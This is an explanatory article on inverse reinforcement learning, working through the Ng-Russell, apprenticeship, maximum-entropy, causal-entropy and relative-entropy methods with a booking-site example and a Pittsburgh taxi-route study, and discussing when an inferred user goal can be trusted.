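# Inferring a user's objective from interaction logs with inverse reinforcement learning, and when the inferred goal can be trusted

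## The inverse problem: from what a user did to what the user wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequential decision problem, where each choice affects later situations. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions, and IRL models the decision-maker as trying to accumulate as much reward as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for good behaviour given a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator, the prediction of taxi routes, and robots that steer around pedestrians. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps,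 where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The same method can be applied to the records that websites and apps keep. An interaction log lists the pages a user saw and what they clicked, but not what they wanted. A designer who could infer that goal from the log could redesign the site to serve it. It is harder to know whether to trust the inferred goal, because different goals can lead people to the same clicks, and people do not always do what serves them best.

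Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). He had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, and cited work on foraging bees, birdsong and the gaits of horses. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had meanwhile studied the same task separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields developed closely related mathematics.

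### One visitor to a booking site

For example, a visitor to a booking site searches for a room and gets a list of offers. The visitor can accept the first offer or sort the list by price, which requires two more clicks and saves £20. The site's log covers 100 such visitors, 73 of whom sorted the list.

The standard model for a situation of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

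- The states are the situations the visitor can be in. Four are enough here: looking at the list, having booked the first offer, having booked the cheaper room after sorting, and having left the site.
- The actions are what the visitor can do. On the list page these are taking the first offer and sorting, with the two extra clicks and the cheaper booking bundled into the second.
- The transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. On a website the designer can change it.
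- The reward function, r(s) or r(s,a), gives the reward for being in a state or for taking an action there.
- The discount factor, γ, is the weight on later rewards. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, with γ usually a little below 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities in T depend only on the present state and action. A policy, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state, so the 100 visitors taken together follow a policy of sorting with probability 0.73. One session produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions with no rewards recorded. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from following it.

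In the forward problem, the analyst has all five parts and computes the policy with the highest value. Suppose each pound saved adds 1 to the visitor's reward and each click subtracts 2. Sorting then adds 20 and subtracts 4, so the best policy sorts. In the inverse problem, the analyst has a set of trajectories and every part except the reward, which must be inferred. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function that "best explains" the behaviour, and much of the difference between methods lies in how "best" is defined.

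### Copying, scoring and inferring

A simpler approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the user's action from the state, treating the log as a set of labelled examples. It has the advantage of not assuming that users want anything or choose well. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) describes its weakness as a lack of robustness, because the model has been trained on only a limited range of states and performs badly when the set-up changes. If the saving from sorting fell from £20 to £5, a model that had learned only that users sort 73 per cent of the time would still predict 73 per cent.

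Arora and Doshi cite Russell's argument that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. A slight change in the transition function can make a learned policy useless, but the reward function still applies and can be used to compute a new policy. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Both uses assume that the estimated reward function or preferences are correct.

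IRL also differs from learning from ratings or comparisons, where someone deliberately evaluates behaviour, for example by picking the better of two short clips of a robot, and the system fits a reward to those judgements. Parr illustrates this with figure skating, where the public sees the judges' scores and has to guess what the judges are rewarding. If each trajectory has one score and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the inference reduces to linear regression. Visitors to a booking site act for their own purposes and give no scores, so the analyst must assume how their actions relate to what they want, usually by assuming that people act optimally or nearly so.

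### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell began with an idealised case in which the policy is optimal and the analyst knows all of it. They assumed a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state, and renumbered the actions so that the policy takes action a1 in every state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

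The proof, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a few lines, starts from Bellman's principle that an optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest long-run value. That value is the reward in the present state plus the discounted value V of wherever the action leads. The present reward is the same whichever action the visitor picks, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Since the policy always takes a1, its value satisfies V = R + γP_a1 V, where R is the list of rewards by state, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R. Substituting this into the comparison produces Ng and Russell's condition:

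(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a1.

It is easiest to read from the right. The inverse matrix turns each state's immediate reward into the long-run total that a user collects by starting there and always taking a1. The first bracket compares the states that a1 leads to with the states that a leads to. So the policy is optimal exactly when taking another action once, in any state, and then returning to a1 would not increase the user's long-run total.

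For a visitor who always sorts, let a1 be sorting. Only the list page matters, because in the other three states both actions lead to the same place. The condition then requires only that the reward for having booked the cheaper room, two clicks later, be at least the reward for having booked the first offer. So £20 is worth at least two clicks to this visitor, and possibly many more.

The zero reward also satisfies the condition, because with R = 0 the left-hand side is zero in every state, whatever the policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate, since it makes every policy "optimal" and is of no practical use. A constant reward has the same problem. If every state gives reward c, then every state has the long-run value c/(1 − γ), so it makes no difference where an action leads. These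 are the simplest of a much larger set of rewards that fit the same behaviour.

Komanduru and Honorio give the condition a geometric form. Each pairing of a state with a rejected action yields one vector, and R must have a non-negative dot product with every vector. They distinguish problems in which no non-zero reward works (strictly, none except a constant reward, which always works), problems in which the policy can at best tie with an alternative, and problems in which some reward makes it strictly best. Transition probabilities estimated from data will be slightly wrong, and even the smallest error can break a tie in either direction, so no finite amount of data can settle whether a tied policy is optimal. Where the policy can be strictly best, Komanduru and Honorio prove that their method finds a suitable reward from a number of samples that grows roughly with the square of the number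 of states.

### The maximum-margin choice

Many rewards satisfy the condition, so Ng and Russell chose the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They measured this separation by taking the gap in long-run value between a1 and the next-best action in each state, then adding up the gaps. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so they capped the size of each reward at Rmax to stop the total from growing without limit. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours simple solutions with non-zero rewards in only a few states. The result is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

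The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes these preferences as heuristics, and the booking site shows how much they affect the inferred rewards. Only the two booked states enter the gap. If λ is below 1, the programme sets the reward for the cheaper room to +Rmax, the reward for the first offer to −Rmax, and all other rewards to zero. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the gap and every reward falls to zero. The visitor's behaviour determined which booking ranks higher, but the sizes of the rewards came from the designer's settings for λ and Rmax, so they don't measure how much the visitor cares about £20.

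*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) offers a related way to avoid degenerate rewards. It compares the demonstrator with a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks actions at random, and selects the reward with the largest average gap between the two. In the paper's numerical experiments, a small number of poor trajectories was enough to exclude useless rewards such as zero. The method still assumes that a large gap is a sign of the right reward, but people's real preferences may well be weak.

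### Matching the demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set an easier goal than recovering the demonstrator's reward function. They sought a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator under that function, and found that this does not require knowing the function.

Their main assumption is that the reward is linear in known features. Each state has a list of measured features φ(s), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature along the trajectories it produces. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). Now take a policy whose feature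 expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

and this holds for every permitted w, including the true one.

On the booking site, the features are extra clicks and pounds saved, and we ignore scaling and discounting because the session is so short. If 73 in 100 visitors sort, the averages are 1.46 extra clicks and £14.60 saved per visitor. Any policy with those two averages earns the same average reward as the visitors did, however much or little they dislike clicking.

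To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one. They look for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and repeat. The procedure stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε over every policy in the collection. The designer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or draw one at random at the start of each session, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the demonstrator's. The weights serve to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

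They also derived a formula for how much data is enough. With two features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of one-tenth of the largest possible value, it gives about 1,750 trajectories for 95 per cent confidence. Their experiments needed far fewer than such bounds suggest. In one, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of which a few carried rewards, and 30 per cent of its moves went astray. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed many more. Two other copying methods, which learned one rule for each region, never performed as well because their rules were too crude to represent the expert's behaviour.

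The second experiment used a driving simulator. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful one and one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced the character of all five. The weights were mostly sensible; the careful style, for example, had a negative weight on collisions. In the style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other traffic, the learned policy stayed in the middle lane all the time, as the demonstrator had, but its weights penalised the right lane (−0.51) more than the left (−0.28). Nothing in the description of that style favours one side over the other, so the weights contained a preference that the driver may never have had.

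That is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because the guarantee compares two policies under one transition function. It no longer holds when a designer changes the environment. Suppose visitors value each pound saved at 1 and each click at either −1 or −5. On the present site, sorting takes two clicks and saves £20, so visitors gain 18 or 10 and would sort in either case. If a redesign cut the saving to £5, sorting would gain them 3 in the first case and lose them 5 in the second. An analyst who had matched the old behaviour perfectly still could not tell which case was true, and so would not know which site to build.

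Mixing can also reproduce the booking log exactly, by sorting in a randomly chosen 73 per cent of sessions and taking the first offer in the rest, but it doesn't explain the split. If all 100 visitors had the same reward and each took a best action, the two actions would have to be equally good. £20 would then be worth exactly two clicks, whether 73 people had sorted or 51. To use the proportion as evidence, the analyst needs a model such as maximum-entropy IRL, in which people choose better options more often but not always.

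## Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Maximum-entropy IRL treats the 73-to-27 split on the booking site as a measure of how much more visitors value one outcome than the other. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method. It keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model's feature totals match the demonstrator's, and adds a rule for choosing among the many models that meet it.

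Such a rule is needed because very odd behaviour can produce the right totals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper on taxi drivers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, and avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

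### The distribution that adds no further preference

The entropy of a distribution over trajectories is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), summed over all possible trajectories. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, published in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without a basis in those facts.

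Write f(τ) for the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and f̃ for the average of those totals in the log. The task is to maximise entropy under two constraints: the model's expected features, Σ P(τ) f(τ), must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier. Let θ be the multipliers for the features, one each, and κ the multiplier for the second constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

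−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + κ = 0.

The −1 and the κ are the same for every trajectory, so log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The multipliers θ serve as the reward weights, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, so θ·f(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. This form of the formula applies only when every action has one certain outcome, as on the booking site.

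### What 73 out of 100 implies

The booking log has only two kinds of trajectory, and Z(θ) cancels when we divide the probability of one by that of the other. What remains is

reward of sorting − reward of the first offer = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

Sorting is therefore worth about one unit more to visitors than taking the first offer. The gap would be 0.04 if 51 visitors had sorted, and 2.94 if 95 had. When we assumed perfectly optimal choice, 51 and 73 sorters led to the same conclusion. If all 100 had sorted, the gap would have no finite estimate, because a larger gap would always fit slightly better. The estimate from 73 sorters out of 100 is also uncertain, with the usual 95 per cent interval running from about 0.55 to 1.44.

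The estimate is for the combined value of two clicks and £20. A pound must be worth 0.1 units if each click reduces the reward by 0.5 units, or 0.25 units if each click reduces it by 2.

### Fitting the weights

Most logs contain too many different trajectories for this shortcut, so the analyst fits θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a recorded trajectory is

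L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ|θ) f(τ).

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. If the log contains more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles should go up. The fit is complete when the two totals agree, so maximum likelihood leads back to the feature matching that the derivation started from. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when outcomes are certain, the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Because the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about average reward also applies.

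On the booking site, a search that starts from θ = 0 assumes at first that visitors sort half the time. The average visitor would then make 1 click and save £10, compared with 1.46 clicks and £14.60 in the log. The gradient is positive for both features, so the first step raises both weights. The search ends at about 0.005 per click and 0.049 per pound. Nobody in the log clicked without saving money, so any pair of weights that gives 2 clicks and a £20 saving a combined value of 0.99 fits equally well. The search reached this pair because of where it started, so the positive click weight is not evidence that visitors enjoy clicking.

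### The backward and forward passes

The sum in the gradient runs over every possible trajectory, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the session. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by passing through the states twice. When outcomes are certain, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination. Working backwards, give each action the weight exp(r) × Z(next state), where r is the reward for the step, and add up the weights of all actions in a state to get Z(s). This is the combined weight of every route from s to the destination.
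2. Divide each action's weight by Z(s) to get its probability.
3. Put probability 1 on the starting state and move it forward, step by step, according to the action probabilities.
4. Add up the expected number of visits to each state and multiply by the state's features. The result is the expected feature total in the gradient.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a first road and then fork. If each route has a total reward of zero, Z is 1 at B and 2 at the fork, so at A the shared road has weight 2 and route 3 has weight 1. Two-thirds of drivers therefore take the shared road and then split evenly, so each route has a probability of one-third.

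Some earlier methods, including the first version of Bayesian IRL, assigned probabilities action by action, scoring each action by the best route it leads to. Both roads out of A lead to equally good routes, so each road gets a probability of one-half. Route 3 therefore has a probability of one-half, and routes 1 and 2 have one-quarter each. The same routes have different probabilities on the return trip from B, because the junctions come in a different order. Ziebart and colleagues object that in such a model the best behaviour may not be the most probable.

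Counting whole routes has a drawback too. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they follow, a driver may well see two options rather than three, but the formula still predicts that two-thirds of drivers will take route 1 or 2. The same problem arises in modeling a website when two buttons do nearly the same thing.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how taxi drivers choose routes. Over 12 weeks they collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map and divided them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

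The states were over 300,000 road segments, and the actions were over 900,000 transitions between them. Twenty-two features described each route, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The destination varied by trip, but all trips and drivers shared one set of weights.

Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them. One comparison model picked the route with the shortest estimated travel time. Another used maximum-margin planning, a refinement of Ng and Russell's maximum-margin choice. The action-by-action model was tested twice, once with its most likely route and once with the highest-reward route under its weights.

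| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

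The 78.79 per cent is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as nearly 80 per cent of paths. The model matched at least 90 per cent of the real route on only about half of the trips. In the last column, the difference of 1.06 means that maximum entropy typically gave the driver's real route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did.

Maximum entropy beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. But most of the improvement over fastest-time routing came from learning drivers' preferences at all, since the action-by-action model had already gained 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. Drivers often care about things other than speed. An earlier study that Ziebart and colleagues cite found that only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest available.

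In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. The model then matched 82.6 per cent of distance and 61.0 per cent of trips. They also switched to training on 80 per cent of the routes and gave each road segment its own weight, so the context may not account for the whole gain. Both papers tested the model on the same road network it was trained on, so they don't show how well the weights would predict routes if the roads changed.

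They also used the fitted weights to infer where a driver was going, which is closer to inferring a user's goal from a single session. For each candidate destination, they divided the combined weight of all routes there from the driver's current position by the combined weight of all routes there from the starting point. They then multiplied this ratio by how common the destination was. Driving away from a destination lowers its ratio. On 1,881 test trips, the guesses were on average 6.70 km from the true destination after a tenth of the trip and 3.32 km after nine-tenths.

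The advantage was smaller for records of people's daily activities. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report a preliminary test on time-use data from 12,248 Americans. Encoding a person's day took 118.3 bits with their model and 122.6 with a simple model that predicts each activity from the previous one. Their model also used the time of day and demographics such as age and gender, which may explain the difference.

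### When an action can have several outcomes

A taxi driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. On a website the same click can have different results, for example when a room sells out while the visitor is deciding. For such cases the 2008 paper multiplies in the probability of each outcome:

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × (product of the transition probabilities along τ) / Z(θ).

An exact version of this approach would need a separate Z for every possible combination of random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues used a single Z for all of them, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. They later described this treatment as approximate.

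The approximation can fail badly when people face gambles. Suppose the booking site adds a mystery-deal button. One time in ten it produces a deal worth 5 units, and otherwise the visitor loses 5, so pressing it is worth −4 on average, while ignoring it is worth 0. The path formula gives the button a weight of 0.1 × e^5 + 0.9 × e^(−5), or about 14.8, against a weight of 1 for ignoring it. It therefore predicts that 94 per cent of visitors will press the button, despite the average loss.

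*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the error. If we move the transition probabilities inside the exponential, each becomes a penalty the size of its logarithm, and a large enough prize can always outweigh that penalty. Here the one-in-ten chance carries a penalty of only 2.3, which leaves 2.7 of the prize, so the modelled visitor behaves as if they could choose to be lucky.

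In the inverse problem, the same error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose only 1.8 per cent of visitors press the button and the analyst knows a loss is worth −5. To make the formula predict 1.8 per cent, the analyst would have to value the prize at about −2.1, although its true value is 5.

### The soft Bellman equation

Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with unpredictable results, because that entropy comes partly from the user's choices and partly from the chance outcomes that follow them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) corrected this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by using causal entropy, which leaves out the chance outcomes. Causal entropy is the sum, over the steps of a session, of the entropy of the user's action given only what the user knows at that step.

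The feature constraints are the same as before, and their multipliers again act as reward weights. The problem becomes one of maximising the expected reward plus an entropy bonus for each choice. Consider one state, and let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of action a there. The best action probabilities q(a) maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).

Setting the derivative to zero makes log q(a) equal to Q(s,a) plus a constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Putting these probabilities back into the expression gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the value of being in the state. The calculation can then move back to earlier states:

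Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation, and the third gives the soft-optimal policy. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same first line, but its second line takes the largest Q(s,a). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the soft value is never below that maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The analyst solves the equations backwards from the last step if the session has a fixed length, or repeats the calculation until the values converge if it is open-ended. Kang also proves that the values always converge to the same solution when γ is below 1.

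For the mystery-deal button, Q is −4, the average result, and the soft-optimal policy presses it 1.8 per cent of the time. The 2008 method's backward pass averages Z over the possible next states, while the new one averages log Z. Because Z grows exponentially with reward, the luckiest outcome dominates the average of Z. Averaging log Z instead weights each outcome's value by its probability.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the two averages are the same, and Gleave and Toyer show that the soft-optimal policy then reproduces the 2008 path formula exactly. The policy does not reproduce that formula when outcomes are random. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) corrects an earlier claim that it does, and shows that soft Q-values must replace the rewards in the exponent.

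As before, the analyst solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the expected features in a forward pass, and adjusts the weights by the observed features minus the expected ones. Gleave and Toyer caution that the weights began as multipliers that enforce a constraint, and that the resemblance to Bellman's equation makes it only "(somewhat) justified" to read them as a reward function.

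Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that, among all models with the required features, the maximum-causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss. They also tested the method on five deliberately noisy recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The controller they optimised for the inferred cost function did better than the demonstrations on the true cost function. A controller based on maximum-margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. They state that their controller can never do worse than the demonstrations, but they derive this from the quadratic form of the helicopter's costs, which a website's reward function may not have.

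### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived these equations from a different starting point. In 1987 John Rust published a model of people who always choose the best action but know things that the analyst does not. The reward for an action is r(s,a) + ε(a). The analyst models r(s,a), but only the person choosing sees ε(a), which might reflect a bad internet connection or a liking for the first hotel in the list.

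Rust assumed that each ε(a) is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with mean zero and scale σ. Under this assumption, the probability that action a has the highest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a), is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), and the expected value of that highest total is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). With σ = 1, these are the soft-optimal policy and the soft value. Kang's proof of the equivalence shows that the same reward function and discount factor give the same Q-values, policy and probabilities for every trajectory in the log in both models.

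The economic version also clarifies the units, since the log-odds of 0.99 on the booking site are the difference in value divided by σ. A gap of one unit could mean that the saving and visitors' private reasons both matter a lot to them, or that both matter little.

Rawat and Rust call the assumptions about ε restrictive and say that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable. One assumption is that private reasons are drawn independently at every choice, which would not hold for a visitor who always dislikes sorting.

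### Is a deviation a mistake?

Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) reject that account in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of drivers recorded by 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. They argue that drivers respond to conditions the sensors miss rather than picking roads at random. They derive maximum-entropy IRL as a special case of a model that assumes, without testing, that every driver chooses optimally.

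A designer could make opposite decisions depending on which of the two readings they use. Suppose σ = 1 and, not counting private reasons, the first offer is worth 0 and sorting is worth 0.99. Suppose also that the booking site removes the choice and takes every visitor through sorting to the cheaper room.

If the 27 visitors who took the first offer made a mistake, they each gave up 0.99. Forced sorting would raise the average across all visitors from 0.73 to 0.99, a gain of about 0.3. If the 27 had private reasons, the average visitor currently gets log(e^0.99 + 1), or about 1.31, and those who took the first offer are, on average, as well off as those who sorted. Forced sorting would then lower the average to 0.99, a loss of about 0.3.

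More data of the same kind would not show which model is right because, as Kang notes, the two are statistically indistinguishable in records of states and actions. There are also explanations between the two. For example, Rawat and Rust discuss work by Matejka and McKay in which the entropy term represents the effort of finding out about the options. Under that interpretation, a visitor who takes the first offer may miss a better deal but still have made a sensible decision about how long to look.

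Recording more context can explain some turns that look random. The taxi drivers rated accidents, construction and the time of day as strong influences on their routes, but the first model included none of these. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports, the share of turns they predicted correctly rose from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent. The model still mispredicted 6.8 per cent of turns, and the GPS traces don't show how many of those were drivers' mistakes.

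## Relative-entropy IRL and other methods that learn from samples

The backward pass of maximum-entropy IRL needs the transition function, which is often not fully known. The designer of a booking site knows which page each button opens, but may not know how often a room sells out while a visitor compares prices. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) replaced the transition function with sample trajectories, collected by running a known policy in the environment.

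### Staying close to a baseline

The method starts from a baseline policy, which describes how people would behave before reward is allowed to explain anything. The baseline policy and the transition function together give each trajectory a probability Q(τ), which is unrelated to the action value Q(s,a). The analyst then looks for the distribution P that departs least from this baseline while reproducing the features in the log. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the departure:

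Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)).

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as P favours trajectories that are rare under Q. Maximum-entropy IRL required the model's features to equal the log's averages exactly. Boularias and colleagues allow a tolerance ε_i for each feature i:

|Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) − f̃_i| ≤ ε_i.

Lagrange's method works as before. With multipliers θ for the features and η for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

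log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

This formula differs from the maximum-entropy formula for deterministic outcomes only by the factor Q(τ). The reward term now scales each trajectory's baseline probability, instead of a starting probability that is equal for all trajectories.

### What the baseline assumes about visitors

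On the booking site, 73 of 100 visitors sorted the list. Suppose the designer believes that visitors with no preference between the outcomes would still take the first offer 60 per cent of the time, because it is at the top. Leaving the tolerance aside, the formula requires

73/27 = (40/60) × exp(gap),

so the inferred gap in reward between sorting and taking the first offer is 0.99 + 0.41, or 1.40. An even baseline gives 0.99. If the designer believed that 80 per cent would sort out of habit, the gap would be −0.39, and the same visitors would appear to dislike sorting. All three models reproduce the 73-to-27 split exactly, so the log cannot show which baseline is right.

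The choice depends on why visitors take the first offer. If its position attracts people who don't care which room they get, the baseline removes an influence unrelated to their goals, and 1.40 is the better estimate. But if the 60 per cent partly reflects a dislike of extra clicks, the baseline removes part of the visitors' goal from the reward. A designer who based a redesign on that reward would then underestimate how much visitors dislike clicking. The designer can't measure the effect of the top position from the original log, but could do so with an experiment that shuffled the list for some visitors.

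Maximum-entropy IRL also involves a choice of baseline. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives it by minimising a divergence, as in relative-entropy IRL, so the two methods belong to the same family. The baseline in maximum-entropy IRL gives every trajectory equal probability, so it depends on how the analyst divides behaviour into trajectories, as in the earlier example of two routes around a small square.

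### A tolerance that depends on the sample size

Boularias and colleagues set the tolerance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value:

ε_i = √(−log(1 − δ)/(2n)) × (1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ) × (max f_i − min f_i).

Here n is the number of trajectories, δ is the confidence level and H is the length of a session. The middle factor is the sum of the discounts over the session, and the last factor is the range of the feature at a single step.

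The booking site example needs only one feature, which is 1 if the visitor sorts and 0 otherwise. There is one decision, so the middle factor is 1. With 100 visitors and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.122. Starting from an even baseline, the closest allowed distribution has 60.8 per cent of visitors sorting, and the inferred gap is 0.44 instead of 0.99. With 10,000 visitors and the same split, ε falls to 0.012 and the gap rises to 0.93. A small log therefore leaves the estimate close to the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters most when data are scarce.

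The tolerance also limits how far the model's average reward can fall below the demonstrator's. An error of ε_i in the average of feature i changes the average reward by at most ε_i|θ_i|, so Boularias and colleagues bound the total difference by Σ ε_i|θ_i|. With 100 visitors, the bound is 0.122 × 0.44, or about 0.05. But 0.44 is the inferred weight, and if the true weight is 0.99, the loss could be 0.12.

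The bound does not require the demonstrator to be optimal, an advantage Arora and Doshi also note. But matching a clumsy demonstrator's features does not show what the demonstrator was trying to do.

### How the transition probabilities cancel

The analyst finds θ by following the gradient, whose component for feature i is

f̃_i − Σ P(τ|θ) f_i(τ) − α_i ε_i,

where α_i is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The middle term is the difficulty, because P contains the unknown transition probabilities.

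Boularias and colleagues factor Q(τ) into D(τ)U(τ). D(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by every transition probability along the trajectory, and U(τ) is the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities. They then run a policy π with known action probabilities, which produces each trajectory with probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities.

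Importance sampling corrects for drawing from the wrong distribution by weighting each sample by its target probability divided by its sampling probability. Leaving out Z(θ) for the moment, the weight is

w(τ) = D(τ)U(τ)exp(θ·f(τ)) / (D(τ)π(τ)) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ)).

The unknown D(τ) cancels. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes Z(θ) as well, so the estimate of the middle term is Σ w(τ)f_i(τ) / Σ w(τ), with both sums taken over the samples.

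Suppose a script clicks at random through a test copy of the booking site. It sorts in 50 sessions and takes the first offer in the other 50. With an even baseline and a gap of 0.99, each sorted session has a weight of 2.7 and each unsorted session has a weight of 1. The weighted share of sorting is 135/185, or 73 per cent, which matches the log.

The transition probabilities still affect the answer, because they determine which pages the script reaches. So the test copy must respond as the real site does, including how often rooms sell out. The analyst also needs to know the probability with which each sampled action was chosen. These probabilities are known for a script, but the analyst would have to estimate them if the samples came from visitors.

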